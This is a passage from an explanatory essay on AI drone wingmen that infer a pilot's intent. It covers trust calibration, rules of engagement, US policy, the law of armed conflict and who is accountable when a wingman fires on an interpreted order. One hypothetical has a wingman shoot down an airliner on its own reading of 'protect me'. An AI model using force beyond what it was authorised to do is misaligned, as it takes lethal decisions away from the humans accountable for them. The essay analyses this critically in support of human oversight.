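Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who looked for threats with two simulated drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60% accurate. With hearsay, the model's typical error was 0.06 for the better drone and 0.08 for the worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without hearsay, the errors were 0.09 and 0.11. But the researchers fitted six numbers to each person's 16 ratings of each drone, so a close fit isn't surprising. A harder test would be to fit the model to the first half of someone's ratings and predict the rest. The participants also weren't pilots. And the model leaves out the order of direct experiences,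 which would matter if first impressions anchor trust.

Pilots appear to judge each wingman separately, even when several fly together. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research by Lyons and others in which fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. The researchers found no evidence that the unreliable drone reduced trust in the others, though it did add to the pilots' workload. Lyons stressed that this was a single study.

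Pilots were right to judge each drone separately if the fault lay in one aircraft, such as a broken sensor. But four wingmen may run the same software. If one mistakes the pilot's turn around a storm for a return to base, the other three would probably make the same mistake, so the pilot should trust all four less.

### After a misreading

*Trust repair* means restoring trust after a mistake. A wingman that wrongly followed its pilot home could report that it interpreted the pilot's turn as a return to base, and that it will ask before ending a search in future.

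The explanation helps the pilot predict what the wingman will do next time, and the promise, if kept, gives them a reason to rely on the wingman again. An apology would do neither. If the software still has no goal for avoiding weather, a persuasive apology could even leave the pilot worse off by restoring their trust without fixing the fault, so the software should be repaired first.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that researchers have focused too much on repairing trust after mistakes. Trust also changes when nobody has made a mistake, and so does the amount of trust a task requires. They propose aiming for *sufficient* trust, meaning enough for the task at hand. To reach it, the team can raise trust, lower it when the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, or change the task so that it requires less trust.

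For example, a pilot might trust a wingman enough to let it search open sea but not beside a neighbouring country's border. If the wingman asked for approval before each turn towards the border, the pilot's existing trust would be enough. Answering these requests takes attention, but the approach works straight away, whereas earning more trust through 16 successes in a row might take several flights.

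The proposal also suits wingmen that pass from one controller to another. Webb and Hunt point out that people will often work with robots that are new to them, and will have to judge them by certificates or the organisation that supplied them. A pilot who takes over another unit's wingman mid-flight is in this position.

Webb and Hunt's framework is meant for mobile robots in search and rescue, and it still needs testing in the air. One weakness is that enough trust to get the job done may still be more than the machine deserves. A team short of time will be tempted to raise the pilot's trust when it should change the task, particularly if software measures trust continuously and flags a low reading as a problem to fix.

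### How to build trust that is deserved

Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, said in July 2026 that "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time" through experience in simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The Emerald Flag exercise should offer some of that experience, since it lets the Air Force test how CCAs work with crewed aircraft (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

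An article from the U.S. Naval Institute makes a similar argument but would start earlier, recommending that the Navy put autonomous aircraft into flight school. Students first learn to fly as wingmen by following a steady lead aircraft, and an autonomous aircraft could take that role on a fixed circuit. Students would then have experience following an autonomous aircraft long before they had to lead one. The article doesn't state official Navy policy.

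Experience can teach pilots when to trust a wingman if it includes failures. A student who follows a drone around a fixed circuit learns that it can hold a course, but not whether it can interpret an order. Even a large exercise may include no serious misreading, which would leave the pilots more confident but no better at spotting one. In a simulator, instructors can deliberately make the wingman misread the pilot. Pilots could then see their own version of the table above, with the mistakes they caught and the ones they missed.

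Another approach is to help pilots understand the machine. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, wants operators involved early in development and given tools to understand how the drones should perform. She says teaming "must be built in from the very beginning" (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). The Naval Institute article suggests specialists who would interpret the AI's decisions for aircrews and monitor its consistency.

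SoarTech used virtual reality to test explanations in the cockpit. One symbol showed the AI's estimate of whether it was winning or losing the dogfight, another showed its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a third warned of hard turns. Pilots found the first useful. The second was difficult to calculate reliably, and Taylor notes that a poor display can damage trust in autonomy that performs well. Taylor adds that calibration sometimes means telling people to trust the system less, which a manufacturer may be reluctant to do. In the transparency experiments described earlier, explanations sometimes made people more willing to agree with bad advice.

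Pilots can also rely on testers' judgment, as they already do when they fly an aircraft that somebody else has inspected. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Army laboratory's work for the centre on test standards for AI-enabled weapons. But when DARPA (2026) announced AI flights in modified F-16s in July, its programme manager, Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how trustworthy it is.

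Testing should arguably come first, because without it nobody knows how much trust the wingman deserves. But a pilot in a turning fight can only use test results that are easy to remember, such as "it reads handovers well but often misreads turns away from the enemy". The Naval Institute article proposes certifying each AI for particular aircraft and missions, just as a pilot qualified on the F/A-18 needs a separate qualification to fly the P-8 patrol aircraft. For inferring intent, certifying each AI for particular situations would be even better.

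### Do pilots trust a wingman more if it reads them well?

None of these studies tested whether fighter pilots trust a wingman more when it infers their intent well. Scielzo and Lin varied how well the software identified targets, and Auto GCAS has almost nothing to infer.

There are hints that pilots would trust a wingman more if it understood their intent. Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS partly because it flew the way they liked, and the Canadian pilots took over from software that taxied safely but too slowly. The Wright-Patterson article mentions another program that annoyed people because it had "zero shared intent with its users". These examples are mostly about matching pilots' general preferences, though, and a wingman would have to work out what a particular pilot wants at a particular moment.

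Good anticipation could also reduce trust. A wingman that acts before its pilot asks is harder to predict than one that waits, and the Swedish experts cared a great deal about predictability. A pilot might find its first few correct guesses unsettling.

An experiment could settle much of this with existing equipment. Fighter pilots would fly the same simulated missions with wingmen that fly equally well but read intent correctly 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. The researchers would ask about trust during the missions and record every time a pilot relied on or overrode a reading. Pilots know what they wanted, so they could watch a replay and mark each reading right or wrong, which would let the researchers fill in the whole table.

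Worryingly, trust rises faster than it should, because routine flying is both common and easy to anticipate. Suppose a wingman reads its pilot's intent correctly 99% of the time in routine flying and 60% of the time in unusual situations. After 200 routine readings with two mistakes, the trust of the pilot in the earlier example would have risen from 0.80 to 0.95. But in the first unusual situation, the wingman would have a 40% chance of being wrong.

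A pilot can reasonably trust a human wingman who anticipates them well in routine flying, because that wingman usually understands the mission, and that understanding still helps when the plan fails. A machine may make the same correct guesses by matching button presses to a checklist, and the pilot can't tell the difference from the cockpit. If the machine also explained itself in fluent, confident speech, the pilot would be even more likely to mistake this matching for understanding.

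Workload makes this worse. The Army aviators accepted more prompts when they were busy, and pilots are likely to be busiest in the unusual situations where a wingman is worst at inferring their intent. A wingman that detects an unfamiliar situation should therefore alert the pilot and do less on its own, even if its inferences have been right all day. It won't detect every unfamiliar situation, so pilots should experience its worst misreadings of their intent in a simulator before flying with it.

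## Who answers for force used on an interpreted order?

Suppose a pilot and an AI wingman are looking for possibly hostile ships in a period of tension short of war. The pilot says "protect me", and then the link between them fails. A minute later the wingman detects an unidentified aircraft 60 kilometres from the pilot, closing at 1,800 kilometres per hour and not answering the radio. It will reach the pilot in two minutes. The wingman has to decide whether the order covers shooting the aircraft down.

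### Said, meant and entitled to authorise

The pilot's order, "Protect me," states a goal but no limits, so an uncrewed aircraft that interpreted it literally could treat it as permission to fire at anything that came close.

The pilot's meaning depends on what had just happened. A pilot who had spotted a missile site on the coast probably wanted a warning and some jamming, while one who had just come under fire may have wanted the wingman to shoot back. If the pilot never considered an aircraft like this one, there is no intention to infer, and the software can only guess what the pilot would have decided.

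The rules of engagement, a higher command's orders about when its forces may use force, determine what the pilot was entitled to authorise. If that day's rules allowed fire only at an aircraft that had attacked or was clearly about to, and only after a person had identified it, the pilot could not authorise the wingman to fire on its own judgement.

| Did the pilot mean to allow firing? | Could the pilot authorise it? | If the wingman fires |
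|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It carries out a valid order, provided the target is lawful |
| Yes | No | It carries out an order the pilot had no right to give |
| No | Yes | It uses force that nobody ordered |
| No | No | It uses force that nobody ordered or could have ordered |

Better inference of intent helps only with the first column. It can't widen the pilot's authority or provide information about the approaching aircraft. If the software is 95% sure that the pilot wanted it to fire at attackers, and 90% sure that this aircraft is attacking, both are true only about 86% of the time (assuming the errors are independent), so about one such shot in seven would be a mistake.

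### The American rules

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human to approve every shot, although many people think it does. The policy requires senior officials to review some kinds of autonomous weapon, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

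Parts of the directive apply to the "protect me" case. Weapons must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If they can't, they must stop or get more input from the operator. A wingman that has lost its link can't get more input, so it would have to stop. The 2012 version also covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft, which engage only targets a person has selected. If such a weapon lost communications, it was not allowed to pick new targets.

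A wingman designed to choose its own targets would be an autonomous weapon and might need the senior review. But the same aircraft could wait for approval on one mission and not on the next, depending on its settings. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that how a force is allowed to use a system matters as well as what the system can technically do.

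Public sources don't make clear whether the 2023 version of the directive is still in force in December 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The memorandum didn't cancel the directive or remove the requirement for human judgment, so both still apply unless the Pentagon has since replaced them. The memorandum's own paragraph on accountability covers free speech, surveillance and privacy, not targeting.

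A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a rushed revision could shorten testing or curtail human judgment over force. Other members of Congress have tried to put human control into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a House bill, H.R. 9729, would make the Pentagon identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending such force.

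The Air Force said during the July missile test that only a human can decide to release a weapon from its wingmen. Under that policy, the wingman in the example must hold its fire unless the pilot had already set parameters that covered this aircraft.

Allies use different wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists "meaningful human control" in British doctrine and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. So a wingman handed from an American pilot to a British one might need different weapons settings as well as a new briefing.

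### The law of armed conflict

International law limits what any of these policies can permit. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the relevant duties most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding.

*Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. The approaching aircraft could be an enemy fighter, a friendly one with a broken radio, or an airliner. In July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew also believed they were protecting themselves, and the airliner hadn't answered their warnings.

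*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the aircraft is a fighter flying over a crowded port, someone has to weigh the pilot's safety against the risk of wreckage falling on people below, and there is no formula for doing so.

*Precaution* means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing methods that reduce harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. With two minutes left, the wingman could call the aircraft on the emergency frequency, point its camera at it and check whether its course follows an airline route, but much less would be feasible with ten seconds left.

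These duties fall on people and states, not on machines. Whoever sends the wingman out must therefore judge beforehand that it will attack only lawful targets where and when it is sent. That judgement is reasonable to expect for a ten-minute patrol over empty sea. It is much harder to make for a long mission near an air route, and harder still if the wingman can change its own task by reinterpreting its pilot's intent.

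Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, reports doubt that AI can reliably follow these principles without human oversight, particularly when telling targets apart or judging proportionality.

### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and November's talks didn't produce one. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons.

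According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), on the last night of the talks Russia wouldn't accept "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and the states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss hosts called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. For at least the next two years, an investigator of the "protect me" case would probably have to rely on the general duties above and on national policy.

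### Does a commander answer for a machine as for a subordinate?

Commanders already answer for people whose actions they can't fully predict. A flight leader who tells a nervous new wingman "protect me" without setting limits deserves some of the blame if the wingman shoots down an airliner. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long line of technologies, including artillery and strategic bombing, that have put distance between the people who use force and those it harms. On this view, AI speeds up the trend but does not change the underlying moral structure. Visser similarly writes that commanders' authority brings responsibility and accountability.

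This position also creates good incentives. A commander who expects to answer for the wingman's mistakes will demand better tests and give narrower orders.

The legal doctrine of command responsibility was written for human subordinates. Commanders can be guilty of a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. An AI wingman can't commit a crime, because it has no criminal intent, and punishing it would be pointless. A court would have to ask instead whether the pilot or a senior officer was reckless in using it.

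If responsibility follows command, the officer who approved the wingman's weapons settings should bear more of it than the pilot. The pilot didn't train the software, can't inspect it and may have had only about two seconds to word the order. The officer had more time and should have read the test results before approving the settings.

### Could it be nobody's fault?

Suppose the aircraft was an airliner, and the wingman shot it down when the pilot had only wanted a warning. The engineers had met every agreed standard, and the commander had relied on their tests. The software had inferred "shoot attackers" from patterns in its training data that nobody wrote or foresaw. The pilot, the engineers and the commander can each honestly claim to have acted reasonably.

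The philosopher Robert Sparrow made an argument of this kind about autonomous weapons in 2007, and others call the result a responsibility gap. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the law lags behind these weapons on who is responsible when they kill the wrong person.

Inferred intent strengthens the argument. With a simpler autonomous weapon, a person at least chooses what counts as a target. A wingman that infers intent supplies part of the order itself, so the pilot can deny having given the order it carried out.

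One reply is that the state still answers for what its armed forces do when no individual is guilty, and it can owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone. People also die in ordinary military accidents for which no single person deserves punishment. Governments can narrow any remaining gap in responsibility by assigning duties beforehand, as H.R. 9729 would. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses oversight across a system's whole life cycle, which would include the people who design, test and update it.

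The reply works only if the named people have real control. Writing the pilot's name on a form would formally close the gap in responsibility, but it would blame someone who could have done little to prevent the mistake.

### Movement and sensing, but not weapons

A third position is that a wingman may use inferred intent to decide where to fly and look, but never to release a weapon. In a hypothetical mission Visser describes, for example, an F-35A commander lets MQ-28 Ghost Bats make small manoeuvre decisions themselves but keeps authority over lethal effects.

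One reason for the rule is that the wingman can usually correct a bad turn but can't reverse a death. Another is that predicting the pilot would approve a shot, even with high confidence, is not the same as having the pilot's approval. Similarly, a surgeon who is 95% sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to get consent if the patient is awake.

The rule could get the pilot killed, because an enemy who knew it could jam the link and then attack, certain that the wingman wouldn't shoot. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes Ukrainian weapons that can still hit a target if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. He calls this an absolute necessity for militaries that face heavy jamming. But those weapons work from a library of targets that people have allowed them to hit, so they don't have to infer whether anyone wanted an attack.

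Movement and sensing can also be dangerous. If the wingman flew straight at the unidentified aircraft or locked a targeting radar onto it, the other pilot could reasonably take this as the start of an attack. The rule would have to restrict provocative manoeuvres as well as weapons.

A conditional order answers much of the objection about jamming. Before take-off, someone with the authority could permit the wingman to fire at any aircraft that fires at the pilot inside a certain area. If the link were lost, the wingman would still be applying a human decision. It could mistake a flare for a missile launch, so testers would need to measure how often that happens. The order should also expire after a set time.

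In the example, nobody gave such an order, and the unidentified aircraft hasn't fired. The wingman should move to where it can protect the pilot, keep its camera on the aircraft, call it and hold fire. The pilot could die as a result, but a wingman that fires based on its interpretation of two words may shoot down an airliner.

### When approval becomes a formality

Now suppose the link still works. The wingman takes a minute to classify the aircraft, and a defensive missile must be launched 30 seconds before the aircraft arrives. That leaves the pilot 30 seconds to answer the message "Hostile aircraft. Fire?" while flying a fighter and perhaps dodging something else.

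*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the common objections to military decision aids, along with a bias towards acting rather than doing nothing.

In March 2003, during the Iraq War, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to make the final decision, which that classification largely determined. They fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both men on board. The British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats and not on identifying false alarms.

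Responsible Statecraft makes a similar criticism of AI-generated target lists. It argues that officers who approve such targets are ratifying recommendations "whose premises they cannot inspect", and that nobody could properly verify 1,000 strikes a day. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that faster targeting can make human judgment procedural instead of reflective. Choosing targets for a bombing campaign differs from defending a pilot, but in both cases the person has too little time and depends on information from the machine.

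A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that approval is a formality. A pilot who refuses only the bad requests can have the same rate as one who refuses at random, as with the two pilots compared in the previous section. To tell the two apart, instructors have to plant requests they know are wrong and count how many the pilot refuses.

Requests from the wingman would also be better if they gave the pilot facts to judge, such as "unidentified, no reply, no weapon fired", rather than just the conclusion "hostile". If the pilot doesn't answer in time, the wingman should hold fire.

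Human judgment is still not reliable. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping it, drawing on a 27-hour firefight that Ramos's Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan. Since people make such mistakes too, the case for a human decision has to be that a person can notice something the software's designers left out. That takes time and information that a rushed approval doesn't provide.

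### What an investigator would need

Investigators used recordings from the *Vincennes* to establish that the airliner had been climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending. An investigator of the "protect me" case would need equivalent records of what the software inferred and why.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| What did the pilot say? | The audio, the software's transcription, any read-back, and the time of each |
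| What did the software think the pilot meant? | Every goal it considered, with probabilities, and the evidence behind them |
| What could the pilot authorise? | The rules of engagement, weapons settings and conditional orders loaded that day, and who approved them |
| What did the software think the aircraft was? | Raw sensor data, each classification and its confidence |
| What did the pilot know? | What was on the screen, for how long, and what the pilot pressed |
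| When did the link fail? | The last message each side confirmed, on synchronised clocks |
| Why did the wingman fire or hold? | The rule or threshold it applied, the options it rejected, and any safety monitor's intervention |

The investigator needs the software's full list of possible goals, because a log of only the goal the software chose wouldn't show whether another was missing from the list. If "warn me" was never on the list, the investigator should look at the engineers who wrote the list before looking at the pilot.

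To judge whether it was reasonable to rely on a logged confidence of, say, 0.93, the investigator also needs to know how often the software had been right at that confidence in similar situations, and whether the commander had seen those results.

Investigators should also be able to rerun the exact software version on the recorded data. They could then change one input, such as the pilot's last turn, and see whether the wingman would still have fired. A language model's later explanation is a poor substitute because it may sound plausible without describing the calculation that led to the shot.

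Storing the data is not very difficult, since two hours of video at a megabit per second takes 900 megabytes and the probabilities would take far less. Recovering it is harder, because after a link loss the most important part exists only on the wingman, which may have crashed into the sea. The aircraft should carry a crash-proof recorder, as airliners do, and send a summary whenever the link returns. Someone other than the squadron and the manufacturer should keep the official copy, since both could have reasons to want it changed.
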